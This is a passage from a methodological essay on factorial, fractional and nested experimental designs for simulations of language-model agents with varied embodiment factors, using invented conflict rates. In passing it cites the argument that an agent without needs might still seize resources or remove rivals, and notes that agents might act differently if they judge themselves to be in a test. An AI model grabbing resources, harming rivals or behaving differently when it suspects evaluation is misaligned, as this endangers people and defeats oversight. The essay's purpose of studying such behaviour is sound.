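| Impossible | Co-location without location | Leave it out, and do not claim an average over all 64 cells |
| Incoherent | A level of contact damage for agents that cannot touch | Run that world once and record no level of damage |
| Not implemented | Starvation without permanent death, in a program that deletes starved agents | Edit the code, or report the gap as a limit of the program |
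| Possible but never met outside a simulator | A robot body that needs no energy | Run it to learn about causes, but give it no weight in a forecast about real robots |

A cell is impossible if its levels contradict one another, and incoherent if one factor has nothing to describe. The six factors don't create incoherent cells by themselves, because each is either absent or present, and "contact is impossible" is true even of an agent without a location. Incoherent cells appear when a factor's levels make sense only if another factor is present. For example, setting damage at 1 or 5 units per blow requires that agents can strike blows.

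Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many options. *Exploiting Constraint Solving History to Construct Interaction Test Suites*, by Cohen, Dwyer and Shi, takes examples from GCC, a compiler that turns source code into machine instructions. According to the GCC manual, one option for ordering instructions "only makes sense" when a second option is on. A simulator can likewise run with a damage setting that nothing uses, and it will produce a conflict rate with no error message.

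The quickest way to show that a cell is possible is to find another simulator that already runs it. For example, Hansen and colleagues' economy has an energy need without permanent death, a combination found in neither of the two grid worlds.

### From 64 cells to 24, and then to 12

Each link between factors rules out a combination of levels, and these combinations can be removed one at a time. The last two rows of the table describe an invented simulator in which agents die permanently if and only if they need energy.

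| Forbidden combination | What forbids it | Cells lost | Cells left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-location without location | Meaning | 16 | 48 |
| Contact without co-location | Meaning | 16 | 32 |
| Energy need without depletability | Meaning | 8 | 24 |
| Energy need without permanent death | The simulator's rule | 4 | 20 |
| Permanent death without energy need | The simulator's rule | 8 | 12 |

Multiplication gives the same result. Location, co-location and contact have eight combinations, of which four are possible: none of them, location alone, location with co-location, and all three. Energy need and depletability have four combinations, of which three are possible. Permanent death can be absent or present in each case, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible cells. Under the simulator's rule, energy need determines permanent death, which leaves 4 × 3 = 12.

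Two of the necessary links hold only if their terms are defined broadly. "Co-located" must cover every distance at which agents can touch, and "depletable" must cover any supply that the agent could in principle be without. Under the narrower definition of a depletable store in the list of six factors, the eight cells in the third row would be possible, because an experimenter can build robots that run on guaranteed mains power. There would then be 32 possible cells, which the simulator's rule would reduce to 16.

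The count of 24 suits an experimenter who does not want to treat a guaranteed energy supply as a separate condition, while the count of 32 suits one who wants to separate needing energy from possibly going without it.

Given the wider definitions, the first 40 cells are necessarily lost, but two edits to the simulator can recover the other 12. Letting stopped agents restart recovers the four cells with an energy need but no permanent death. Adding a cause of death unrelated to energy, such as the limited lifespan in *TerraLingua*, recovers the eight cells with permanent death but no energy need.

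Most of the 24 possible cells are empty only because nobody has run them. The five published simulations occupy three to five cells, depending on how one resolves the unclear entries for contact and co-location, so at least 19 cells have no data from these simulations.

Incoherent cells can distort results even when every run works. Suppose the experimenter adds a seventh factor, damage per blow, with a low and a high level. Agents can touch in only 6 of the 24 cells, so there are 30 distinct worlds, 12 with a level of damage and 18 without one. Crossing damage with every cell would produce 48 worlds, including two copies of each of the 18. If high damage raised conflict by 8 wherever agents could touch, averaging over all 24 cells would give an effect of only 8 × 6 / 24 = 2, because the other 18 comparisons would be between a world and its own copy.

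### Enumerating the allowed cells

With six factors, a short program can list all 64 combinations and delete those that break a rule. Larger designs can have too many combinations to list. Cohen and colleagues describe a model of GCC's optimiser, the part that makes the compiled program faster or smaller. It has 189 options with two settings and 10 with three, which gives about 4.6 × 10^61 configurations, and 40 constraints make about a quarter of them illegal. The testers therefore write each constraint as a logical formula and check each proposed configuration with a solver, a program that looks for settings that satisfy all the formulas at once.

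The solver also finds exclusions that nobody wrote down. They give a small example in which one rule requires *h* to have its first value whenever *g* does, and another forbids *f* and *h* from both having their first values. So *f* and *g* can't both have their first values, although no rule includes both. Their GCC model contained two such implicit constraints. The embodiment factors also have one. Contact requires co-location, which requires location, so contact without location is excluded.

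Testers usually take the program as it is and only need to know which configurations to avoid. An experimenter also needs to know why a combination is missing, so each constraint should be labeled as either necessary or simulator-made. In the causal models of Beckers and colleagues, necessary links belong among the constraints, which hold under every intervention, while a simulator's rules belong among the equations, which an intervention can replace.

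An implied link is necessary only if all the links it comes from are necessary. In the invented simulator, permanent death requires an energy need, and an energy need requires depletability, so no agent can face permanent death without a depletable supply. The second requirement is necessary, but the first comes from the simulator's design. If a programmer gives agents a limited lifespan, they can face permanent death without a depletable supply.

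Once the labels are in place, the procedure is short:

1. Write every link as a forbidden combination and label it.
2. List the cells allowed by the necessary constraints alone.
3. List the cells that also obey the simulator's rules.
4. Edit the code to add the cells that appear only on the longer list.
5. Run every cell on that list and check that each factor still fits its definition.

For the invented simulator, the two lists have 24 and 12 cells. The last step can reveal rules nobody knew about, such as when the program stops working without a map because its code for eating looks up the agent's square. This step should also include deliberate attempts to break the settings. Where contact is meant to be impossible, the experimenter can script one agent to push another and confirm that nothing happens. Ordinary runs might not reveal that contact is still possible, since language-model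 agents may never try to push.

Software engineers have developed related methods for families of programs that share most of their parts. A feature model represents each program in the family as a set of features, much as a cell is a set of levels. *Automated analysis of feature models 20 years later* reviews how computers can extract information from such models, and Galindo, Benavides and colleagues map the field's development since 2010 in *Automated analysis of feature models*, using 423 sources. One standard check looks for features that no valid program can contain. An experimenter who ran the same check on a design would find that a rule against co-location also prevents contact in every cell, so the contact factor never varies.

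When there are too many cells to run, testers can use a constrained covering array, a set of configurations that includes every allowed combination of a chosen number of settings at least once. Cohen and colleagues build these arrays one configuration at a time and check each against the constraints. In their earlier work, these checks increased computation by more than 56% across three case studies. By reusing information from previous checks, they reduced it to about the amount needed when constraints are ignored.

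For the embodiment factors, six worlds are enough to include all 56 allowed pairs of levels.

| World | Energy need | Depletability | Location | Co-location | Contact | Permanent death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
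| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

These worlds make a good first test of the code, because a fault that depends on two settings could appear in at least one of them. They do not replace a run of all 24 cells, since a fault might depend on three settings. Worlds chosen to expose faults also may not suit estimating effects, which raises separate problems when cells are missing.

### Brunswik's objection

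Results from a cell that runs correctly may still generalize poorly outside the simulator. The psychologist Egon Brunswik raised a similar objection to laboratory experiments in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), arguing that they tie together variables that vary separately in ordinary life and separate variables that ordinarily go together.

His example of artificial tying is a classic Galton bar experiment, in which an observer compares the lengths of two lines. Both lines are at the same distance, so the longer line also casts the longer image on the retina. A correct answer therefore does not show whether the observer responded to the line's physical length or its image length. The all-or-nothing comparison of agents with and without bodies has the same fault, because energy need, location and the other embodiment factors change together.

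Putting the lines at different distances separates a line's length from the length of its image, because a nearby line casts a longer image than a distant line of equal length. But the result may depend on the sizes and distances the experimenter chose. A full factorial design runs every combination equally often, which reduces the correlation between the factors to zero. Brunswik counts this as an artificial untying, since few things in ordinary surroundings are completely unrelated. He still regarded factorial designs as an improvement on changing one variable at a time, because they let experimenters study several variables together.

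His alternative, representative design, samples situations much as a survey samples people. In a study first published in 1944, an experimenter interrupted a student during her daily routine and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object and its distance. Brunswik analysed the 93 of 174 situations in which the measured extent was at right angles to her line of sight. The largest extent was about 100,000 times the smallest.

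Her estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the physical sizes on a logarithmic scale, and 0.98 after Brunswik controlled statistically for the size of the image on the retina. Because the sizes ranged so widely, the correlations were high even though she was sometimes wrong by a factor of three or four. Still, the study separated physical size from image size without arranging any objects.

It also shows how hard it is to say which variables naturally go together. Physical size and image size correlated at 0.70 across all 93 situations but at only 0.14 among the 59 objects larger than 10 centimetres. Brunswik traces part of the pattern to the limit of near vision, about ten inches, because nobody can make a tiny object look large by bringing it closer than that. Since each correlation is natural for some set of objects, an experimenter who wants realistic combinations must first decide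 what those combinations should represent.

In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage connect this method to Brunswik's view that people learn how reliably one thing in their surroundings indicates another, and substitute one clue for another when necessary. A judge deciding on bail, for instance, might use a defendant's age as a clue to community ties when nobody has recorded those ties. An experiment that made age and ties independent would remove the relationship the judge relies on. We might then learn little from the experiment about how the judge decides in court.

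Brunswik was writing about living organisms, but a similar argument could apply to the assumptions that language-model agents bring to a prompt. If an agent with no need for energy still acts as though food matters, the cause may be a habit that suits almost every body described in its training text. That result would be a fact about the model, but it would not show that location causes conflict in agents that understand they need nothing.

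### Two grotesque noses

Brunswik and Reiter drew simple faces and varied the forehead, the mouth, the distance between the eyes, and two features of the nose. Each had three levels, so a full factorial design would have had 243 cells, one for each face. Two of the nine possible noses looked so grotesque that the experimenters feared people would stop taking the task seriously. They dropped the 54 faces with those noses and showed ten adults the remaining 189.

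Brunswik's case against factorial designs mentions both combinations that are incompatible in nature and others that are merely unrealistic. Co-location without location is a contradiction, so an experimenter has to leave it out. Grotesque noses can be drawn, and the experimenters had already drawn them, so leaving out an odd face requires a reason.

The fear of spoiling the task was a good reason to drop the two noses. Likewise, an agent told that it has a body, needs nothing and cannot die might conclude that it is in a game or a test, and that conclusion could change all of its behaviour. But dropping strange cells makes the results harder to analyse. After the two noses were dropped, the two nose features no longer varied independently, and Brunswik found that the standard analysis of variance couldn't handle the incomplete part of the design without makeshift assumptions.

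Findings from simplified drawings may also not carry over to real faces. Samuels later chose ten of the drawings that people had found most expressive and matched each with a photograph of a face with the same proportions. She argued that those proportions mattered much less in photographs. Brunswik replied that one photograph per drawing proved little, since the photographs also differed in hair colour, wrinkles and clothing. He wanted either many photographs for each of the ten drawings or at least one for each of the 189. Comparing one simulated world with one robot laboratory would have the same weakness, because the two would differ in far more than the six factors.

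### Map every possible world, or sample real ones?

The same disagreement has returned in recent work on how to combine results from many experiments. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) criticise testing one theory at a time under one set of conditions and assuming that the result holds elsewhere. The title comes from the psychologist Allen Newell, who compared this style of research to a guessing game. Almaatouq and colleagues argue that researchers count on journals to bring the separate findings together, and that this happens inefficiently or not at all.

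The proposed remedy, integrative experiment design, begins by listing the ways in which experiments on a question could differ, which defines a space of possible experiments. Researchers run a sample of these experiments and judge theories by how well they predict the results of new ones from the same space. The 24 allowed cells form a small space of this kind. With a list of them, the designers of the five simulations would have seen how their worlds were related and which comparisons nobody had made.

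Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024), in *Representative design*, object that integrative design cannot guarantee that results will generalise beyond the experiments. A space built from every combination of variables is likely to contain situations that people rarely meet and others that cannot exist. Sampling that space more densely does not show which situations resemble the world. They would rather define the situations of interest first and sample from those, following Brunswik's method. They would still allow systematic experiments, but want researchers to place them within a representative design.

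Part of this objection is easy to answer, because writing down the necessary constraints removes the situations that cannot exist, whatever one thinks about the rest. The rare situations are harder to deal with, and for them the two approaches serve different purposes.

Representative sampling has trouble when real systems never vary in the feature under study. Brunswik wanted to separate variables during the analysis instead of the experiment, which works only if they sometimes occur apart. In a linear analysis with two factors, a correlation of *r* between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1 / (1 − *r*²), compared with uncorrelated factors. A correlation of 0.14 adds about 2% to the variance, 0.70 almost doubles it, and 0.99 makes it about 50 times as large. All working robots need energy, so a sample of them, however large, could not show what would happen without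 that need.

It is also unclear which population an experiment on artificial agents should represent. Robots that need no energy do not exist, but programs that never have to look for energy are common, and most of them have no position on a map. Whether an agent with a location is unusual therefore depends on whether the population is robots or customer-service programs. The population could also change as people find new uses for agents, whereas Brunswik could assume that the student's surroundings next month would resemble those he had sampled. Dhami and colleagues advise against being dogmatic about representative design and recommend judging when it is worthwhile.

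### When does an unusual cell help?

An unusual cell of the design can reveal a cause that ordinary conditions hide. Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage clamp puts a neuron in a state that would not occur during an undisturbed nerve impulse. Physiologists still learned from it how the neuron's ion channels work, because the channels respond to voltage in the same way with or without the clamp. An unusual condition is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as the same process operates there as in ordinary conditions.

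A body with no energy need is useful in the same way. On Omohundro's argument, such an agent could still have reasons to take resources or remove a rival if its goals made this worthwhile. Someone who traces conflict to hunger would expect much less conflict. Experimenters cannot use the ordinary cells to separate these views, because agents there have goals and also need energy. If agents on a grid kept attacking one another after the experimenter removed the need for energy, hunger could not be the whole explanation.

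Including the same cell in an average is misleading when people read the average as a forecast. In the invented example where contact raised conflict by 4 without an energy need and by 16 with one, the main effect of 10 gave the two conditions equal weight. For a warehouse in which every robot needs energy, the relevant figure is 16. If a tenth of the agents in another setting had no energy need, and the table's effects held separately for agents with and without the need, the figure would be 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 4 = 14.8. If researchers publish the result for every cell, readers can choose weights that suit their own setting, which they can't do with the main effect alone.

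Choosing better weights doesn't help if agents behave differently in the unusual cell because they find it unbelievable. Comparing that cell with a nearly identical one can test for this. Suppose agents start with 50 units of energy and lose 0.01 per step over 1,000-step episodes. Each uses only 10 units, so none can run out unless another agent takes its energy. If the rules forbid taking energy, running out is no more of a danger than in a world with no energy need. A large difference in conflict between the two worlds would therefore probably come from the prompt's wording.

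To predict how real robots behave, it makes sense to start from a realistic world and change one thing at a time, which is the order Holleman and colleagues favour. An experimenter could simulate a warehouse with charging stations, ordinary tasks and batteries that run down at a typical rate, then remove only the need for energy. The altered warehouse would still be a cell that no real robot occupies. The realistic version provides the forecast, and the difference between the two versions estimates how much of the conflict in that warehouse depends on needing energy.

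## Can a fractional design avoid the impossible cells?

Under the wider definitions of co-location and depletability, 40 of the 64 cells are impossible. A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen part of the full design, often a half or a quarter, and still gives an estimate of every main effect. When the link is between two factors, such as energy need and depletability, no fraction can avoid the impossible cells and still separate the effects of the two factors. A fraction can avoid an impossibility that involves three factors, but it then relies on strong assumptions about interactions.

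### Half of a 2 × 2 × 2 design

Consider energy need (N), location (L) and permanent death (P), in agents that all have a depletable store. All eight combinations are possible. For each factor, +1 means present and −1 means absent. A fractional design can use four of the eight cells by taking the four combinations of N and L and setting P to their product. Statisticians call this rule, P = NL, a generator. The conflict rates in the table are invented.

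| N | L | P = NL | Conflicts per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 7 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 7 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 17 |

Suppose permanent death has no effect in this world, so the other four cells would have the same rates for the same N and L. In the half-fraction, the estimate of a main effect is the average of the two cells with the factor minus the average of the two cells without it. This gives 13 − 7 = 6 for energy need and 12 − 8 = 4 for location, which are both correct. It also gives 12 − 8 = 4 for permanent death, although the true effect is 0.

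The false estimate of 4 comes from the interaction between energy need and location. Location raises conflict by 8 among agents that need energy and does not change it among the rest. In Pashley and Bind's convention, the interaction is half of that difference, or 4. The column for P is identical to the product of the columns for N and L, so no analysis of these four cells can separate the two effects, a problem called aliasing. The design estimates only the sums P + NL, N + LP and L + NP. The estimates for N and L were right only because LP and NP are zero in this example.

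Any column multiplied by itself is all +1s, so multiplying both sides of P = NL by P gives I = NLP, where I is a column of +1s. Every alias can be derived from this defining relation. For example, multiplying both sides by N gives N = LP. The three-factor interaction cannot be estimated at all, because its column never varies.

A design's resolution is the number of letters in the shortest "word" of its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral. The half-fraction above has resolution III, so it keeps main effects separate from one another but mixes them with two-factor interactions. A resolution IV design also keeps main effects separate from two-factor interactions, but may mix those interactions with each other.

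Researchers use fractional designs in practice. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* tested six changes to an audit report, which shows professionals how well they are doing. The design's defining relation, I = ABCDEF, cut 64 combinations to 32 and gave resolution VI, so each main effect shared its estimate only with a five-factor interaction. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven components of therapy at resolution IV. The main effect of one component, training in concrete thinking, shares its estimate with two four-factor interactions and one five-factor interaction. Sharing an estimate with three other effects implies a quarter-fraction, or 32 of the 128 combinations.

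An experimenter who distrusts an estimate can run the other half later, provided every cell in it is possible. *Generators and defining relationships* describes a factor whose effect has the opposite sign from the one expected, which might be due to the factor or to its alias. In the invented example, the complementary half (P = −NL) estimates P − NL and gives −4. Averaging 4 and −4 gives the true effect of permanent death, 0, and half the difference between them gives the interaction, 4.

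### Are the interactions small?

Yu and Ding (2024), in *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies*, describe two principles behind these designs. Effect hierarchy means that low-order effects usually matter more than high-order ones, and effect sparsity means that only a few effects are important. Both principles came from agricultural and industrial experiments. Yu and Ding think the principles apply in many other fields, but advise researchers to check them against their knowledge of the subject. The audit experiment relied on both to treat interactions of four or more factors as negligible.

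Fractional designs may be misleading in experiments on conflict. Suppose agents fight only if they need energy, have a location and can die permanently, and the conflict rate is 8 when all three conditions hold and 0 in the other seven cells. In the full design, all seven effects, including the three-factor interaction, equal 8 / 4 = 2. The half-fraction that contains the cell with conflict gives an estimate of 4 for every main effect, twice the true size. The other half contains no conflict and gives an estimate of 0 for every effect. Two laboratories using different halves to study the same simulator could therefore disagree about whether these factors affect conflict at all.

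Donations in Hansen and colleagues' economy similarly appeared in only one of four conditions. With this pattern, the two main effects and the interaction are equal in size. A resolution of IV or higher would keep such an interaction from being mistaken for a main effect, but it also makes impossible cells harder to avoid.

### Why every pair of levels appears

If depletability (D) in the wide sense replaces permanent death as a factor, two of the eight cells are impossible, because energy need implies depletability. The table sorts all eight cells by the product of their factor levels.

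| Energy need | Depletability | Location | Product | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | +1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | +1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | +1 | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | +1 | Yes |
| No | No | No | −1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | −1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | −1 | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | −1 | Yes |

Each half-fraction contains one impossible cell. No other choice of cells avoids this if each factor must be present in exactly half of the chosen cells and no two factors may be correlated. *Generation of Fractional Factorial Designs (2009)* shows that, for three two-level factors, only the full design and these two half-fractions meet those conditions.

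The same thing happens with any number of factors. Take any two factors, A and B, in a regular fraction with *n* cells, meaning a fraction built from generators as above. Each column and each product of columns is either constant or split evenly between +1 and −1. If A, B or AB were constant, the defining relation would contain a word of one or two letters. Resolution III or higher rules out words that short, so A, B and AB are each evenly split and add up to zero over the fraction.

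The expression (1 + A)(1 − B) / 4 equals 1 in a cell that has A but not B, and 0 in every other cell. Adding it up over the fraction therefore counts the cells with A and without B. Multiplied out, the total is

(*n* + sum of A − sum of B − sum of AB) / 4 = *n* / 4.

For any two factors A and B, a quarter of the cells have A without B. If A is energy need and B is depletability, those cells are impossible.

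Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, state the general version. An orthogonal array has strength *t* if every combination of levels appears equally often in any *t* of its columns, and the resolution of a regular two-level fraction is its strength plus one. A resolution III fraction therefore has strength 2, so it includes every pair of levels for any two factors. Fractions that cannot be built from generators also include every pair if their strength is 2. One array they print has 12 runs and can hold up to 11 factors, and each pair of levels appears in exactly three runs for any two columns. An experimenter who assigned energy need and depletability to two of those columns would have three runs that could not be carried out.

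The audit experiment's design would do even worse with all six embodiment factors. It would run 32 of the 64 cells, and 8 of these are impossible because they have an energy need without depletability. The links among location, co-location and contact rule out 12 more, which makes 20 of the 32 impossible. The complementary half also contains 20 impossible cells.

One kind of regular fraction avoids the impossible cells while letting both energy need and depletability vary. Its defining relation includes ND, so the two factors are always both present or both absent, which makes it an all-or-nothing comparison for these factors. Suppose the conflict rate is 4 with neither, 5 with depletability alone and 20 with both (invented numbers, the same with and without a location). This fraction compares 20 with 4 and gives 16 as the combined effect of the two factors. It leaves out depletability alone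 as well as the impossible combination, so it cannot show that depletability alone accounts for only 1 of the 16.

### Agents that cannot move, start apart and touch

The pairwise argument does not apply to an impossibility that needs three factors. For example, two immobile agents that start out of each other's reach cannot touch, but any two of these three conditions (immobility, starting apart, and touching) can hold together. Immobile agents can touch if they start side by side, agents that start apart can touch if one walks over, and immobile agents can start apart and never touch.

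If each condition is coded as +1 when it holds and −1 when it does not, the codes for the impossible cell multiply to +1. The half-fraction containing only the cells whose codes multiply to −1 therefore leaves it out.

| Can the agents move? | Where do they start? | Do they touch? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Apart | No |
| No | Together | Yes |
| Yes | Apart | Yes |
| Yes | Together | No |

All four cells are possible, each condition holds in two of them, and every pair of levels appears once.

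The triple is impossible only if nothing else moves the agents and they start too far apart for either to reach the other. If a third agent could push one into the other, or the floor could carry them, two immobile agents that start apart might still touch, and the experimenter could run that cell.

The experimenter also has to control contact, because the factor here is whether the agents actually touch, not whether they could. The program would have to make one agent walk over and touch the other in the third cell and keep them from touching in the fourth. It should start counting conflicts only after the scripted touch.

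This half-fraction has resolution III, with a minus sign in its defining relation. The estimated effect of being unable to move is therefore the true effect minus the interaction between starting apart and touching. That interaction might well be large, since an agent could react differently to a touch from a neighbour than to one from a stranger who has crossed the map. Running the complementary half as well would normally separate the two effects, but that half contains the impossible cell.

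Pashley and Bind chose the sign of a defining relation for a similar reason when they analyzed four pesticides and body mass index. Among 1,259 people, only one had a particular combination of exposures. They excluded that combination by taking the half of the combinations with a product of −1. This also excluded seven others, including the largest group, of 426 people, and left 523 people.

A fraction of resolution R has strength R − 1, meaning that it includes every combination of levels for any R − 1 factors. It can therefore avoid an impossible combination only if specifying that combination takes at least R factors. A resolution IV fraction would include immobile agents that start apart and touch, because that combination involves only three factors. Raising the resolution, which usually improves a design, makes it less able to avoid impossible cells. *A necessary and sufficient condition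 of existence of orthogonal arrays (1996)* addresses the wider mathematical problem of when such arrays can leave out given combinations.

### Incomplete factorial designs

An experimenter can also give up the regular pattern and use whatever cells are available. *Incomplete factorial designs for randomized clinical trials* (Byar, Herzberg and Tan, 1993) proposed this for trials in which some combinations of treatments would not be reasonable, interesting, feasible or ethical. The paper aimed to keep some of the efficiency of a factorial design and acknowledged that some of its other advantages could be lost.

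Pashley and Bind work through a 2 × 2 × 2 design with one missing cell, where two factors are present and the third is absent. If the factors are energy need, location and permanent death, the missing cell has agents that need energy and live on a map but do not die permanently. Any grid world that deletes starved agents lacks this cell. Pashley and Bind consider three estimates of a main effect. These estimates are applied here to energy need, using the invented rates from the first half-fraction.

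| Method | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use the half-fraction without the missing cell | N + LP | 6 |
| Drop the missing cell's partner and average the other three comparisons | N + (−NL + NP + NLP) / 3 | 4.67 |
| Use only the two comparisons where L and P are both absent or both present | N + NLP | 6 |

The missing cell's "partner" is the cell that differs from it only in energy need. Without this pair, three comparisons between agents with and without the need remain. They show rises of 2, 2 and 10, which average 4.67, below the true main effect of 6. The estimate is too low because two of the three comparisons involve agents without a location, for which energy need has little effect.

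(Pashley and Bind print the interactions in the second row as −NP + LP + NLP. LP cannot belong there, because it adds the same amount to both cells in each comparison and so cancels. Their own definitions give the version in the table.)

The half-fraction happens to give the right answer here because location and permanent death do not interact. Pashley and Bind prefer the estimate in the last row because a three-factor interaction is more likely to be negligible than a two-factor one. But each factor needs its own selection of cells, so the estimates for different factors come from different parts of the data.

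Whether the cleaner estimate is available depends on which cells are missing. Return to energy need, depletability and location, with both cells that have a need without depletability missing. There are two ways to build a cleaner estimate for energy need:

- Compare agents with and without the need where depletability and location are both absent and where both are present. This requires agents with a need but neither depletability nor location, which are impossible.
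- Compare them where exactly one of the two is present. This requires agents with a need and a location but no depletability, which are also impossible.

Each version loses one cell, and Pashley and Bind say this pattern rules out both. The effect of depletability has the same problem. The effect of location does not, because an experimenter can compare agents with and without a location when need and depletability are both absent and when both are present.

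Yu and Ding give a general condition for recovering effects when cells are missing. If certain interactions are assumed to be zero, the remaining effects are recoverable if and only if those assumptions determine the average outcome in every missing cell. Assuming that the three-factor interaction is zero is not enough here, because that gives one equation for two unknown cells. Also assuming that location interacts with neither of the other factors doesn't help, because those assumptions also determine only the difference between the two missing cells. To recover the main effects, one has to assume that need and depletability do not interact.

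Under that assumption, the rates of 4, 5 and 20 imply a rate of 20 + 4 − 5 = 19 for agents that need energy but could never be without it. Such agents cannot exist, so the 19 is meaningless. An analyst using regression software can make this assumption without noticing. Pashley and Bind warn that a regression on data with missing combinations drops some interactions, which amounts to assuming they are zero, and that the usual output does not make clear how this mixes the effects.

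### Three cells out of four

With only energy need and depletability, three of the four cells are possible.

| Cell | Need (N) | Depletability (D) | N × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depletability only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The problem is easy to see when absence is coded as 0 instead of −1. The interaction column is then identical to the need column, so the interaction cannot be estimated, however many runs are added. Three averages are just enough to estimate a baseline and two effects, leaving nothing to test whether those effects add.

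The two factors are also correlated. With equal numbers of runs in each possible cell, a third of the runs have the need, two thirds have depletability and a third have both. The covariance is 1/3 − (1/3 × 2/3) = 1/9, and each factor has a variance of 2/9, so the correlation is (1/9) / (2/9) = 0.5. This correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1 / (1 − *r*²) = 4/3.

The uneven split between levels also reduces precision slightly. Suppose an experimenter has 120 runs and the outcome has variance σ² in every cell. A full four-cell design without an interaction would compare 60 runs with 60, giving the estimated effect of need a variance of σ²/60 + σ²/60 = σ²/30. The three-cell design compares the 40 runs that have both factors with the 40 that have depletability only, so the variance is σ²/20, or 50% more. The three-cell design would need 180 runs to match the full design's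 precision.

An experimenter who cares only about energy need can recover the lost precision by dividing all 120 runs between the two cells with depletability, but those runs give no information about the effect of depletability. Optimal design is a systematic search for the cells and numbers of runs that estimate a stated model most precisely. Statistics software such as JMP can run this search under constraints. Users can list disallowed combinations, or set linear limits on continuous factors that they cannot vary independently.

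Estimating a baseline and the main effects of the six embodiment factors takes at least seven cells. The six worlds that covered every allowed pair of levels are therefore too few, though they can expose faults in the code. Seven possible cells can be enough: one with no factors; one with depletability; one with depletability and need; one with location; one with location and co-location; one with location, co-location and contact; and one with permanent death. Each effect in this design is the difference between just two worlds, and the design cannot detect interactions. An optimiser can find a more precise design that uses more of the 24 possible cells, but the experimenter still has to specify which interactions to include.

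### What the estimate is supposed to equal

Fractional and incomplete designs leave cells out of the experiment, but those cells remain in the definition of the effect. Pashley and Bind point out that their estimands and aliasing formulas require unobserved combinations to have well-defined outcomes. The main effect of energy need in the two-factor example is half of (20 + *x* − 5 − 4), where *x* is the conflict rate among agents that need energy without depletability. If *x* were 0, the effect would be 5.5, and if it were 40, the effect would be 25.5. Since no such agents can exist, neither *x* nor the main effect has a value.

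If we assume that the factors do not interact, the effect of need is the same with and without depletability, so the calculation does not require *x*. Pashley and Bind consider such a case and conclude that the main effect would still not be of scientific interest if some of the outcomes that define it are undefined. They recommend an estimand that uses only well-defined outcomes, which here would be the conditional effect of energy need among agents with a depletable supply.

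The half-fraction of agents that touch needs the same care, even though it includes only possible cells. The full main effect of mobility would average four comparisons, but one of them requires the impossible cell, in which immobile agents start apart and touch. An experimenter can instead define the effect as the average of the three comparisons that exist. The half-fraction will recover that average if each factor has the same effect in every comparison that exists, but may miss it otherwise. Running all seven possible cells is safer if resources allow.

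Cells that are possible but expensive to run do not raise this difficulty. If simulating a town for 15 days is expensive, an experimenter can run half of the possible worlds, state which interactions the estimates assume to be small, and run the other half if a result looks odd. The same is true of cells that a program does not yet implement. In the invented simulator where agents die permanently if and only if they need energy, four of the eight combinations of energy need, location and permanent death are missing. The half-fraction P = NL still needs two of them, one with an energy need but no permanent death and one with permanent death but no energy need, because it must include every combination of levels for any two factors. The experimenter therefore has to make both edits to the code, but has two new worlds to test and run instead of four. The other two missing worlds would also have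 conflict rates, so anyone who doubts the assumptions can run them and check.

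## What does a nested design estimate?

The effect of energy need among agents with a depletable supply involves only cells that exist. A nested design builds in this restriction from the start. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments with Branching and Nested Factors*, Hung, Joseph and Melkote (2009) define a nested factor as one that exists only within a level of another factor, called the branching factor. They simulated cutting hardened steel with two kinds of tool edge. One had a chamfer, a sloping edge whose angle and length they could vary, and the other had a fixed shape. Edge shape was therefore the branching factor, and angle and length were nested within the chamfered edge.

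*Optimal Experimental Design in the Presence of Nested Factors* (Goos and Jones, 2019) gives a simpler example with two machines, only one of which has a switch. An investigator can compare the machines and can estimate the switch's effect on the machine that has it, but the switch's average effect across both machines is undefined.

Under the wider meaning of "depletable", an experimenter can vary energy need, like the switch, only among agents with a depletable store.

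### Two effects from three cells

The percentages in this table are invented. D is 1 if agents have a depletable store, and N is 1 if they need energy.

| Agents | D | N | Episodes with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No depletable store | 0 | No value | 10% |
| Depletable store without a need | 1 | 0 | 14% |
| Depletable store with a need | 1 | 1 | 32% |

Giving agents a depletable store without a need raises conflict by 4 percentage points. Among agents that have such a store, adding a need raises conflict by another 18 points. The design cannot estimate the effect of need averaged over both levels of depletability, because that average would include agents with a need but no depletable store, a combination that is impossible.

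The model has a conditional term for the need:

conflict rate = 10 + 4 × D + 18 × N (last term only if D = 1)

Regression software usually requires a value for N in every row, so an analyst might enter 0 for agents without a store. The software would then print 18 next to "energy need", and readers could mistake that number for a main effect. A label such as "need, given a depletable store" avoids this.

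The effect of the branching factor also needs a clear definition. Cheng, Wu and Huwang (2006), in *Statistical modeling for experiments with sliding levels*, describe an analysis by Hamada and Wu (1995) that first averages over the nested levels. Here that would give (14 + 32) / 2 − 10 = 13 points for depletability instead of 4. Unlike the 4, which compares two specific cells, the 13 depends on the mix of agents. If 80% of the agents with a store also had a need, the same calculation would give 18.4.

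The smaller effect is much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, an experimenter would need about 85 independent episodes per cell to detect the rise from 14% to 32%, but over 1,000 per cell to detect the rise from 10% to 14%.

The precision of the estimates also depends on how the episodes are divided. Splitting 300 episodes evenly between the two branches leaves only 75 for each of the two cells with a store. Giving each of the three cells 100 makes the estimate for need more precise without making the estimate for depletability less precise, assuming outcomes vary equally in every cell. The cell with a store but no need could reasonably get a few more than the others because it appears in both comparisons.

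### One experiment or two?

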